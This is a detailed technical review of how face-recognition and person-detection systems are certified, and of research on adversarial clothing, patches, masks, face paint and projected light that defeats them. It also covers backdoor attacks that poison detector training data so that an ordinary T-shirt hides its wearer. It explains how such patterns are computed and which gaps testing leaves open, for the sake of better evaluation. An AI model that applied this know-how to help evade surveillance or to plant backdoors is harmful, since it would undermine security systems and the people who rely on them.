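The plus sign in a BioLevel's name means that the laboratory measured ordinary recognition errors on at least 245 subjects instead of 25. It doesn't change the limit on successful attacks, which is 15% for both BioLevel 1 and BioLevel 1+ and stricter for BioLevel 2.

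FIDO laboratories must give the supplier the recipes and materials for the chosen attacks well before the test. A pass therefore shows that the product can handle attacks its developers had time to prepare for. The certificate gives the level achieved. The error rates for each attack species are in a laboratory report that only the supplier may pass on, so buyers should ask the supplier for it.

### Reading an iBeta result

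iBeta's pass marks are much lower than FIDO's, but a score of zero doesn't mean that no attack can succeed. In the full-system test at Level 1, each species gets 60 presentations. By the "rule of three", a standard approximation for tests without errors, zero successes in 60 independent presentations is consistent with a true rate of up to 5% (3 ÷ 60). For Level 2, the 2022 comparison doesn't specify whether the 1% limit applies to each species or to all presentations together. If it applies to all 750 in the PAD-only test, one mask could account for all seven permitted successes.

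A supplier that passes may also have failed earlier. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article based on interviews with iBeta staff, suppliers may retry twice after failing the readiness review and once after failing the test. Retesting is reasonable if the supplier has fixed something, and a buyer can ask what changed.

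The same article announces a Level 3 for face systems that uses custom-made, hyper-realistic masks and sets looser limits on time and money. Testers adapt the lighting and surroundings to the product. Level 3 is much closer to a determined attack than the lower levels are, but the article gives no pass mark.

iBeta's 2022 comparison attributes the levels to the ISO standard. This is wrong, and VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a supplier's glossary page, calls it the most repeated mistake in the industry. The levels belong to iBeta's own programme. iBeta itself tells clients that they may not describe a product as certified by ISO.

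Levels from different schemes don't correspond. iBeta compares its Level 2 to FIDO's Level B and gives latex masks as an example of both. However, FIDO's 2025 requirements put silicone, ceramic and theatrical masks in Level C, which laboratories don't have to test. An iBeta Level 2 result may therefore be evidence that a product detects silicone masks, but a FIDO certificate is not.

### NIST's evaluation of 2023

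Buyers can learn little from certification about how products compare. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on the same images at NIST. Developers submitted the algorithms in January and February 2023, so the results are not a guide to current products.

The algorithms were *passive* and software-only, meaning they analyzed a finished photograph or video without requiring the person to do anything or using special sensors. NIST tested them on about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. All 82 algorithms attempted to detect impersonation, but only 27 attempted to detect *evasion*, NIST's term for what concealers do.

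The table shows the share of attack photographs that the algorithms missed when NIST set each one to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. Each row ranks the algorithms separately, so "best" and "tenth" refer to different algorithms from row to row.

| Attack type | Impersonation: best | Impersonation: tenth | Evasion: best | Evasion: tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 47% | 13% | 55% |
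| 2 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 12% | 64% |
| 3: flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 59% | 62% | 90% |
| 5 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 82% |
| 6: protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 51% |
| 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 42% | 14% | 84% |
| 8: photograph, printed or on a screen | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
| 8, cropped to hide hands and frame | 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
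| 9 (undisclosed) | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 41% |

No single algorithm achieved all the results in the "best" column. The one that came first on evasion types 1, 2, 5 and 7 missed 57% of the silicone masks and 82% of type 4. If an attacker picks the type an algorithm detects worst, that 82% matters more than the four first places. About two thirds of the 27 evasion algorithms did no better than the tenth-place results, so those results aren't a low bar.

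Evasion looks harder to detect, even with the same objects. Types 3, 4 and 8 had the same number of images in both tasks, because NIST reasoned that anyone who impersonates another person also hides their own identity. The best miss rate for type 4 was 13% in the impersonation task and 62% in the evasion task. Part of the gap could arise because there were fewer evasion algorithms to choose from, but it also appeared within individual products. One algorithm missed 1% of silicone masks when tested on impersonation and 60% when tested on evasion. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers build the two functions for different attacks. A supplier's result for one function is poor evidence about the other.

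Miss rates also depend heavily on the threshold. The same evasion detector would have missed only 1% of the silicone masks if NIST had let it flag 4.1% of genuine photographs instead of 1%. Getting the miss rate for Type 4 down to 1% meant flagging at least 19% of genuine photographs, whichever evasion algorithm NIST used.

All the algorithms had higher error rates when the pictures were cropped to remove the attacker's hands and the edge of the photograph or tablet. Some had probably learned to recognise the edge of a tablet more than the flatness of the face. A system that crops each face before checking it would lose those clues.

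Video helped some algorithms and hurt others, though NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better. On photographs, the combination beat the best single algorithm for every type of impersonation and most types of evasion.

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could already detect well. It kept the other six secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to them. This makes the test more realistic, but nobody outside NIST can tell whether type 4 is make-up, a printed pattern or something else. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the products detect adversarial clothing.

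### Conditions the tests leave out

The table checks the FIDO scheme, iBeta's first two levels and NIST's evaluation against five conditions that matter for worn and carried objects.

| Condition | FIDO | iBeta Levels 1 and 2 | NIST 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding from recognition | No: only acceptance as the enrolled person counts | No measure of whether the wearer escapes a search | Yes for PAD, but without a watchlist search |
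| Computed adversarial pattern | Not among the listed species | Not among the typical attacks | Unknown, because six types are secret |
| Print worn away from the face | Not among the listed species | Not among the typical attacks | Not among the disclosed types |
| Uncooperative person at a distance | No: users present themselves to a device | No such condition in the published set-up | No: cooperative people near the centre of the picture |
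| Gait | No listed species; a supplier would have to propose some | No | No |

iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing* includes hiding from a watchlist in its description of presentation attacks. Its full-system test, however, measures only how often impostors get accepted. The PAD-only test would show whether a product flags a mask, which is useful to know, but not whether the wearer would otherwise have been recognised.

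The ISO/IEC standard's classification of known attacks allows for synthetic patterns, masks and abnormal walking, but a laboratory can conform to the standard without testing any of them.

FIDO's rating rules tend to exclude computed patterns from testing. An attack is rated Level C, and so left out, if it needs any one of an expert, more than a week's work or custom-built equipment. Developing a pattern may well need an expert. BEAT would score this effort separately from the effort of using the finished pattern, but FIDO does not. A pattern that anyone can download and print could therefore stay in Level C until the FIDO Alliance revises its ratings, which it expects to do as knowledge of attacks spreads.

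Laboratories do have some freedom, since they must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology. But they must first check that each object is suitable for matching against the volunteer's record, for example by testing whether another biometric system, without PAD, accepts it. A paper mask of the volunteer should pass this check, but a pattern computed to fool one model might not, because other systems may not match it to the volunteer.

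### When no response is a success

The main gap comes from how the tests treat a system that finds no face. FIDO counts a failure to acquire a face as a presentation but not as an error. If a product doesn't react to some material, the laboratory may stop after three instruments and record an IAPAR of 0%. NIST went further and counted every image an algorithm failed to process as a detected attack.

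Both rules make sense for a login, because a phone that doesn't respond to an attacker stays locked. But they produce the wrong result for a watchlist camera, where a wearer whose face goes undetected walks past unidentified.

Suppose a hat prevents a camera from finding the wearer's face in all 150 presentations. Under FIDO's rule, the attack would have a 0% success rate, and under NIST's rule, it would count as detected all 150 times. The wearer would have walked past a police watchlist camera 150 times without an alert. The recordings could be identical in all three cases. Anyone who relies on a login test to judge a surveillance system therefore needs the number of non-responses.

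Adding a certified PAD component to a street camera wouldn't solve this. It can't check a face that the detector hasn't found, and it would also raise many false alarms. At the 1% false alarm rate NIST used, PAD would flag about 410 of the 41,000 faces the police estimated at Oxford Circus in one deployment, compared with the seven or so false matches expected from face recognition at a threshold of 0.60. The number could be higher, since NIST's genuine pictures showed cooperative people with neutral expressions. NIST also counted ordinary surgical and fabric masks as evasion attacks. An algorithm that flags every such mask does well in the evaluation, but in a winter crowd it would mostly direct officers to people wearing masks because they have colds.

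iBeta also offers ad hoc tests with conditions agreed with the client. A buyer could commission one with patterned clothing, people who don't look at the camera and non-responses counted as misses. The result would be evidence about that set-up, and the supplier's existing certificate would neither predict it nor cover it.

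## Clothing and carried objects that defeat person and object detectors

Certification tests provide little evidence about objects that stop a camera system from detecting a person at all. Since 2019, researchers have made such objects and tested them on volunteers. Most are clothes printed with computed patterns. They usually target the *person detector*, because the tracker and face recogniser depend on its bounding boxes.

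In most of this work, the designers attack public research models, to which they have white-box access. Many of these models belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all the boxes in one pass over the image. Others include Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then examines them, and Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models.

### How researchers compute a pattern

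A program pastes a pattern onto pictures of people, runs the detector and measures how confident it is that the wearer is a person. It uses the gradients to change the colours so that this confidence falls, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of passes through the training pictures. In general form, it looks for the pattern p that minimises

average of C(x, t(p)) over pictures x and random changes t, plus a × N(p), plus b × V(p)

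C is the detector's confidence, and t is a random change in how the pattern looks, such as its size or angle. N penalises colours that can't be printed, V penalises fine noise, and the weights a and b set how much each penalty counts.

The confidence term must be chosen carefully because a detector proposes many boxes for each person, and the person is detected if any one of them scores above the cut-off. Suppose one pattern leaves four boxes with scores of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and another leaves all four at 0.40. At a cut-off of 0.50, only the second pattern hides the wearer, even though its average score is higher. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) minimise the average score. In *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) minimise the highest score.

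Averaging over random changes is called *expectation over transformation*. At each step the program draws a new size, angle, brightness and contrast, and often a distortion that imitates wrinkled cloth. Without these changes, the program tends to find a pattern that depends on exact pixels the camera will never reproduce. Suppose one pattern lowers the confidence to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.80 from either side, an average of 0.55, while another gives 0.40 from all three directions. Using only front views would select the first pattern, which fails when the wearer turns, but averaging over all three views would select the second. The method covers only the changes that the designer simulates, so a pattern computed for distances of up to 4 m may well fail at 15 m.

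The printability penalty is needed because a screen can show colours that ink on fabric can't. It is usually the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Without it, the printer substitutes other colours, and the shirt no longer carries the pattern that the program tested. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows only printable colours from the start, so it doesn't need the penalty. Hu and colleagues' objective has no printability penalty, though random changes in brightness and contrast probably provide some protection.

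The noise penalty, called *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With black as 0 and white as 1, a row of 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row of 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. From further away, the camera may merge each pair of pixels into one. The first row then becomes uniform grey, while the second still has a black half and a white half. Without the penalty, the program could rely on detail that only a close camera can capture.

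### From a carried board to patterned cloth

In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a computed patch on cardboard, which a person held in front of the body to hide from a detector. The board was flat and had to face the camera. In 2020 Xu and colleagues put a patch on a T-shirt. To model the wrinkles, they filmed someone in a checkerboard shirt, measured how the squares moved, and distorted the patch in the same way during optimisation. They reported a 57% success rate against YOLOv2 in physical tests.

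Hu and colleagues copied the two patterns onto clothes and filmed three people turning slowly, 2 m from the camera. The patterns had some effect when the wearer faced the camera but lost it as they turned, because the camera then saw only a distorted piece of the pattern.

Covering the garment with copies of a patch only partly solves this problem, because the camera may capture fragments of several copies but no complete one. On digital images, the 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy across all thresholds, from 1.00 to 0.35, while random pieces cut from a sheet of repeated patches lowered it only to 0.83.

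Hu and colleagues therefore optimised a texture so that any piece of it would fool the detector. They also treated opposite edges as joined, so that the texture could repeat without a break. Random pieces of this texture lowered the average precision to 0.36, almost as far as the complete 2019 patch did. On real wearers, the success rate, averaged over cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt. Clothes with random colours scored 9%. The texture was least effective from the side, where the camera sees less cloth, and its effect fell with distance.

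*AdvReal* (2025) compares patterns directly at three distances. The researchers printed each pattern on shirts and trousers, covering the same area each time, and photographed the wearers about 37 times at each distance. The table shows how often YOLOv5 failed to detect the wearers in good light.

| Pattern | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried patch of 2019, moved to clothing | 81% | 35% | 27% |
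| T-shirt pattern of 2020 | 81% | 73% | 8% |
| Natural-looking patch of 2021 | 65% | 14% | 0% |
| Repeating texture of 2022 | 97% | 82% | 21% |
| AdvReal pattern computed on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% |

All four older patterns had lost most of their effect by 4 m, which is close for a surveillance camera. The AdvReal pattern stayed effective in good light, but in poor light its success rate fell from 94% at 3 m to 34% at 4 m. The paper's conclusion that distance has little effect is therefore too strong. Its 70% figure against YOLOv12 comes from the digital tests, although the abstract presents it as a physical result.

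### When a misplaced box counts as a miss

Researchers usually count a person as detected only if the detector draws a box in roughly the right place with a high enough confidence score. They measure the box's position by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted box and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. If the predicted box covers exactly the lower 40% of the true box, the IoU is 0.4. With a required IoU of 0.5, this counts as a successful attack, even though an operator would see a box on the person's legs.

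The minimum IoU required for a correct box can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In digital tests of patterns computed on the detector under attack, *AdvReal* reports a success rate of 99.6% against Faster R-CNN when the minimum is 0.5, but only 6.7% when it is 0.1. The detector therefore still drew a confident box over some part of the person in about 93% of the images. The attack mostly misplaced the box rather than removing it, although the paper describes the result as nearly complete suppression. The same change in threshold lowered the success rate against YOLOv2 from 87% to 45%.

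A misplaced box matters much more to a car that has to know where a pedestrian is standing than to an alarm that only has to register that somebody has entered a yard. A tester should set the IoU threshold to suit the system's purpose and also report the success rate at a low IoU threshold.

### Prints that look natural

A bold computer-generated print may hide its wearer from a detector but attract the attention of people nearby. Yan and colleagues describe three ways designers have tried to make such prints less conspicuous. Some fix an artistic style, some start from a chosen picture and stay close to it, and others use an image generator restricted to one subject, such as a dog. Each approach limits the patterns the program can try, which usually weakens the attack.

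Yan and colleagues let the program change a picture's subject as well as its details, so a dog may become something else. Their best patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision on digital images to 4.4%, compared with 9.7% for the best earlier patch. They also asked 45 people to choose the four most natural-looking patches from a set, and 34 chose the same patch by Yan and colleagues.

However, the participants compared adversarial patches with each other, so the study doesn't show whether a guard would notice one among ordinary T-shirts. Automatic measures can't replace human judgments. For example, the image-quality model used in *AdvReal* gave the bold texture of 2022 a much higher score than the natural-looking patch of 2021. To support a claim that a garment is inconspicuous, a tester needs judgments from people who see it worn in a realistic setting.

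Adversarial patterns can also be designed as camouflage, since people are used to seeing irregular patches of colour on clothing. In 2023 some of the researchers behind the repeating texture published AdvCaT, a camouflage print made of coloured regions whose positions a program adjusts. A year earlier they had avoided 3D models because rendering software reproduced moving cloth poorly, but they optimised AdvCaT on a 3D body with simulated wrinkles. Later designers have done much the same.

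### Recent outfits on real wearers

Three recent projects extend this approach to complete outfits. Zhou and colleagues aim to hide the wearer throughout a walk. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The table compares their physical tests.

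| | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Shirt, trousers and hat | Shirt and trousers | Shirt and trousers |
| Wearers | Not stated | Not stated in the main paper | 5 |
| Distance | 3 m at the start of each video | Not stated in the main paper | 2 to 15 m |
| Directions | Full circle, in steps of 30° | Full circle | Full circle |
| Recordings | 48 videos of about 3 seconds | Not stated in the main paper | 116 videos, 5,220 image pairs |
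| Success | 86% of frames on YOLOv3 | Above 90% at most angles | 61% to 79%, depending on the detector |
| Ordinary clothes | No figure | "Almost no attack effectiveness" | 9% to 20% |

#### Hiding for a whole walk

A low average detection confidence over many views can still include a few in which the wearer is clearly detected. Zhou and colleagues simulate a complete walk and give the most weight to the frames with the highest confidence. For a walk of two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, their settings give the first a weight of about 83% and the second 17%, so the program works mainly on the frame in which the wearer is more likely to be detected.

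In the physical test, the detector missed the wearer in 86% of frames, but only 19 of the 48 videos (40%) counted as completely undetected. The gap is partly because a frame counts as missed if either the confidence or the IoU is below its limit, while a video counts as undetected only if both stay below their limits throughout. The video figure is still the better guide to whether someone could cross a camera's view undetected, and each video lasted only three seconds.

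Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and made new clothes for each version.

| Version | Frames missed | Videos wholly undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 86% | 40% |
| Without the patterned hat | 62% | 13% |
| Without extra weight on the worst frames | 71% | 4% |
| Without realistic cloth simulation | 57% | 2% |

Cloth simulation made the largest difference, which is good evidence that a pattern has to be computed for moving fabric. The hat probably helps because the head is a strong cue for a person detector. The outfit also worked on detectors it wasn't designed for, though less well on some. The wearer went undetected in 84% of frames with YOLOv8 and 63% with Deformable DETR.

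#### Camouflage from tiles

In AdvTiles, the program adjusts the shapes inside 76 small tiles and chooses which tile goes in each position on the clothing. The choice of tile is all-or-nothing, which normally provides no gradient, so the program draws the clothing with one tile in each position but calculates the gradient as if it had used a weighted mixture of them all. Besides lowering the detector's confidence, the program has to use a variety of tiles, match their shapes where tiles meet and avoid abrupt colour changes there.

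On digital images, YOLOv5 missed 97.5% of people in AdvTiles camouflage and 12.8% of people in random camouflage. Much of the advantage over older patches comes from covering more of the body. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 2019 patch over the whole outfit, its success rate rose from 13% to 62%. The AdvReal pattern's success rate rose from 73% to 97%, about the same as that of AdvTiles, so the main advantage of AdvTiles over a repeated AdvReal pattern is that it looks like camouflage.

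The digital results also show why tests need a baseline at every distance. At 3 m, the detector missed 96% of people in AdvTiles and 17% in random camouflage, a difference of 79 percentage points. At 9 m, it missed 61% and 32%, a difference of 29 points. Reporting only the 61% would attribute to the pattern many misses that happen because people look small at that distance.

Comparisons with rival designs are less reliable. Wang and colleagues measured a digital success rate of 74% on YOLOv5 for AdvCaT, a 2023 camouflage pattern, but *AdvReal* reports 0% on the same detector. Zhou and colleagues measured 41% on YOLOv3. The three teams rendered people at different distances and resolutions, and may have computed the AdvCaT pattern on different models. Each team also ranked its own design first. A buyer can't conclude that a product resists AdvCaT if the pattern used in the test might not have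 worked on any detector.

#### Ordinary and thermal cameras together

Zhu and colleagues designed clothing that gets round the defence of adding a thermal camera. Ink has little effect on the heat that a body gives off, so they cover some areas of the clothing with thin metal film, which looks cool to a thermal camera, and print colours on the rest. An earlier design put a film over the print, which blocked 30% of the light and made the colours harder to see.

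The program has to decide both where the film goes and which colours to print, and each decision affects the other. At every step, it adjusts only the colours in a random part of the pattern and only the film layout in the rest. Without this procedure, success on digital images fell from at least 99% to between 46% and 88%, depending on the detector.

The tests covered four ways of combining the cameras: merging the two images at the start, merging the features extracted from them, merging the final detections, and running two separate detectors. Averaged over all the detectors, the clothing succeeded in 99.6% of digital tests and 71% of physical ones. In the physical test, the detectors missed about 14% of people in ordinary clothes and the same share of people in clothes with a random arrangement of the same film and colour. This is strong evidence that the computed design, rather than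 the materials alone, caused the effect.

The clothing evaded the visible-light detector in 61% of images and the thermal detector in 64%. If a system raises an alarm when either detector finds a person, the wearer has to evade both at once. From these two figures alone, that could have happened in anywhere from 26% to 61% of images (the lower bound is 61% + 64% − 100%, calculated before rounding). Anyone testing such a system should therefore count the pairs of images in which the clothing evades both detectors.

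A pattern made for one type of system may not work on another. On digital images, a pattern computed for a system that merges features evaded the separate detectors only 0.4% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues computed one pattern on all four types together, the success rate reached 96%. That pattern also succeeded in 76% to 99% of cases on four other systems that they hadn't used to compute it. Keeping the exact model secret therefore offers limited protection against an attacker who can train on several similar ones.

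### Carried objects and printed text

Carried objects are easier to make than a tailored outfit, but there is less evidence from physical tests that they work. Zhu and colleagues included in their tests a hand-held patch from an earlier project on visible and thermal cameras. People holding it were missed in 21% to 33% of images, on average about 13 percentage points more than people in ordinary clothes. The test put the patch at a disadvantage because it works best within about 30° of the front and the cameras filmed from all sides. Its result from the front alone would be more relevant to a doorway, where people walk towards the camera.

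Yan and colleagues attached 40 by 40 cm prints to volunteers and photographed them in several places. In the pictures, detectors miss people or find them with less confidence. This shows that the prints can work, but the paper gives no physical success rate.

Written words can mislead models trained on images and text together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The label needed no optimisation, because CLIP had learned to associate written words with the things they name. The test used a close-up photograph and had CLIP choose between categories, so it is weak evidence that a slogan on a bag would hide its carrier from a person detector. Testers still have reason to include objects with readable text when a camera system uses such a model.

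### When an ordinary T-shirt is the trigger

All the patterns so far exploit weaknesses that normal training leaves in a detector. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker creates the weakness by interfering with the training. For example, he could add pictures of people in a particular T-shirt and leave out the boxes that mark them as people. The detector learns to ignore anyone wearing the shirt and otherwise works normally. The shirt, called the *trigger*, needs no computed print. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used a shirt bought online.

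In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested T-shirts and hats as backdoor triggers on four detectors. They considered backdoors introduced by an outside supplier of poisoned training data, by a contractor who trains the model, or through a pretrained model that the buyer starts from. In the first two scenarios, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most videos, despite changes in distance, angle and lighting. Faster R-CNN was harder to compromise through poisoned data alone, but not when the attacker controlled the training.

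The 2022 and 2025 papers both describe 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, so they probably share their recordings and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) provides separate evidence, using a printed face as the trigger. The attack succeeded 58% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned and 85% of the time when 5% was poisoned. Poisoning 50% of the data raised the success rate by only another five percentage points.

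Checking the training data may not reveal a backdoor. *TransCAB* (2022) describes one with clean annotations, meaning that the labels look correct to a person reviewing them. Ma and colleagues found that the compromised detectors performed as well as clean ones on normal pictures, so measuring accuracy on a validation set without the trigger can't expose the backdoor. A test with adversarial patterns would probably miss it too, since the trigger could be any garment.

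Testers therefore need to know who supplied and labelled the data, who trained the model and which earlier model it was based on. A physical trial may still turn up a clue, such as one plain shirt that hides everyone who wears it while similar shirts have no effect. The tester can then run the same recordings through a detector trained independently on other data. If that detector finds the wearers easily, a planted trigger is a plausible explanation. Further training on the buyer's own pictures doesn't reliably remove the trigger. When Ma and colleagues tried this with a compromised CenterNet model, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on average.

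## Accessories, masks and printed faces that defeat face recognition

Adversarial clothing usually stops a person detector from drawing a box around the wearer. Most accessories that target face recognition leave the face detector working, but shift the wearer's embedding too far from his own record or too close to somebody else's. On a watchlist camera, the wearer then looks like any passer-by who isn't on the list.

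### Pushing away from one record or pulling towards another

Designers compute these patterns with much the same optimisation method as for clothing, but they replace the detector's confidence with a similarity score. A concealer's program looks for the pattern p that minimises

average of S(f(x, p), e) over pictures x of the wearer

Here f(x, p) is the embedding of picture x with pattern p in place, e is the wearer's enrolled embedding, and S is cosine similarity. An impostor's program instead maximises the average of S(f(x, p), g), where g is the target's embedding.

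*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes an objective with a "push" term and a "pull" term, but its targeted impersonation attacks succeeded only 27% of the time on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs.

A rough calculation shows how much harder impersonation is than concealment. Suppose embeddings have 512 entries and an object adds a disturbance to the wearer's embedding that is twice as long as the embedding, at right angles to it, and otherwise random in direction. The wearer's similarity to his own record falls from 1 to 0.45 (1 ÷ √5), which is below a match threshold of 0.64, so the system no longer recognizes him. If his similarity to a particular stranger's record started at 0, it will usually stay within 0.1 of 0, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.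 Such an object will therefore almost never make him pass for that stranger.

### Why the threshold decides the result

The same score has opposite results for the two kinds of attacker. If the threshold is 0.64, the system doesn't count a score of 0.60 as a match, so a concealer stays hidden and an impostor is kept out. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 makes the same score a match, and the system then recognises the concealer and lets the impostor in.

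Whether a silicone mask defeats face recognition can depend on the system's match threshold. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test of custom masks of eight people on two commercial systems. With the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the masks matched their targets in at most 28% of cases. At 0.01%, the systems rejected the masks.

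A tester should therefore try impersonation at the loosest setting the operator may use and concealment at the strictest.

### Glasses, hats, stickers and masks

Wei and colleagues trace physical attacks on face recognition back to 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed computed textures on spectacle frames. A later version used a neural network trained on pictures of real glasses to make the printed glasses look more ordinary. In a small test of this version, the recogniser mistook the wearer for somebody else in at least 81% of video frames in every concealment attempt, according to Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues. In the impersonation attempts, it identified the wearer as the target in 68% of video frames on average.

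Spectacle frames leave little room for a pattern, so designers moved on to larger areas. AdvHat (2020) puts a printed sticker on a hat. Another project uses ordinary stickers and computes where on the face to put one and at what angle. A guard looking for strange prints could easily miss this. A third group stuck up to ten computed markers on a face and achieved some impersonations, but it had detailed information about the recogniser and tested only a few wearers.

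Fabric face masks have even more room for a printed pattern. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* that one patterned mask lowered the average cosine similarity on the recogniser ArcFace by 0.554. That drop would reduce a score of 0.80 to about 0.25. Part of it may come from the mask covering the nose and mouth, not from the print.

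### Patterns made without access to the target

Kaznacheev and colleagues computed a grey patch for the forehead without using a model's gradients. Their program submits pairs of pictures to ArcFace and receives only similarity scores. It starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random blobs, keeps the one that lowers the wearer's similarity score most, and repeats. The search takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

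Limiting queries is a weak defence against this. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that one cloud service limits paying customers to ten queries a second by default. At that rate, 20,000 queries take just over half an hour. An attacker can also avoid the limit by running the search on a public model.

The digital tests also included a plain grey rectangle and a picture of another person's forehead. The table shows how often each object lowered the wearer's similarity below the threshold on a standard set of photographs.

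| Object on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% | 58% |
| Computed patch | 81% | 86% | 99% |

On ArcFace, the computed pattern accounts for nearly all of the effect. On FaceNet, which the program never queried, another person's forehead already hides the wearer in 68% of cases, so the 86% is much weaker evidence that the computed pattern transfers. FaceNet seems easy to disturb with anything that looks like skin.

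In the physical test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. There are no physical results for the rectangle or the other person's forehead. The rates depend on who else is in the database, because a frame counted as misidentified if an unrelated person's picture scored higher than the wearer's own. ArcFace still ranked the wearer first in about three frames out of ten, so a watchlist system that checks every frame would have many chances to recognise them in a one-minute encounter, provided that their score also reached the threshold.

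Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera as a strict black box. The wearer holds a phone near his mouth, and its screen shows a pattern that a program computed from his photograph. The program minimises the sum of his similarity scores on three public recognisers, on the reasoning that a pattern that works on all three is more likely to work on an unknown one.

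Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials per design. The best design made the camera return the wrong identity in 56% of trials. Three older designs, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. At least some of these were designed for print, so the comparison may understate how well they work. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen, but give no rates.

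The design that succeeded in 56% of trials includes a penalty for fine noise. Without the penalty, the success rate was 48%, although the paper presents dropping the penalty as an advantage of using a screen. The difference is ten trials with only five wearers, so it may be due to chance.

The camera's average face-detection confidence was higher with the new patterns than with the older ones. This helps someone hiding their identity, because a "no face" report may prompt a guard to look up. Holding a phone to the mouth is also ordinary behaviour, so staff have no obvious reason to stop someone who does it.

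### Painted faces

Face paint covers more of the face than a patch and needs no special equipment. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for one simple pattern that would work on every face. They used a program to adjust the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons to minimise the cosine similarity between pictures of the same person. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, including some without paint and some with a random pattern.

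The table shows how often recognisers correctly matched photographs of the same person.

| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (one of two versions) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of ten recognisers | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern was clearly more effective than random paint, but most of the stronger recognisers still matched over 90% of the pairs. The program computed the chevrons using full access to TransFace, yet they disrupted FaceNet far more. Kaznacheev and colleagues' patch was also more effective on FaceNet than on the model used to compute it. Strong black-box transfer may therefore be due more to a weak target than to the attack, so a buyer should check which recognisers the tests used and how old they are.

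Simulation exaggerated the effect of the patterns. Before painting anyone's face, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the image generator in ChatGPT to add the patterns to existing photographs. The chevrons cut average accuracy to 26% on these pictures, compared with 80% when painted on real faces. The simulation was still useful for ranking the patterns, because the chevrons were the most effective in both tests.

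The paint moved the scores of most recognisers towards the threshold, but often not past it. Genuine pairs started with a wide margin because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues had set each threshold on unpainted pictures from the same sessions. Several participants reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use a stricter threshold, which is plausible, but nobody measured it.

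Borsukiewicz and colleagues also expect face paint to work better against searches of very large databases. More comparisons produce more false matches, so the operator has to raise the match threshold, and a smaller drop in score is then enough to hide someone. However, an officer can easily notice a person with bright chevrons on his face. Borsukiewicz's team accepts that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide people better.

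### Light and 3D surfaces

Projected light can change the appearance of a face without covering it. Before 2020, researchers had built a cap with infrared lamps to do this. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), the attacker calibrates a camera and projector to the surroundings once and can then target several enrolled people in turn. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, cite the same flexibility as a reason to use a projector instead of a realistic mask, which is hard to make and often fails liveness detection.

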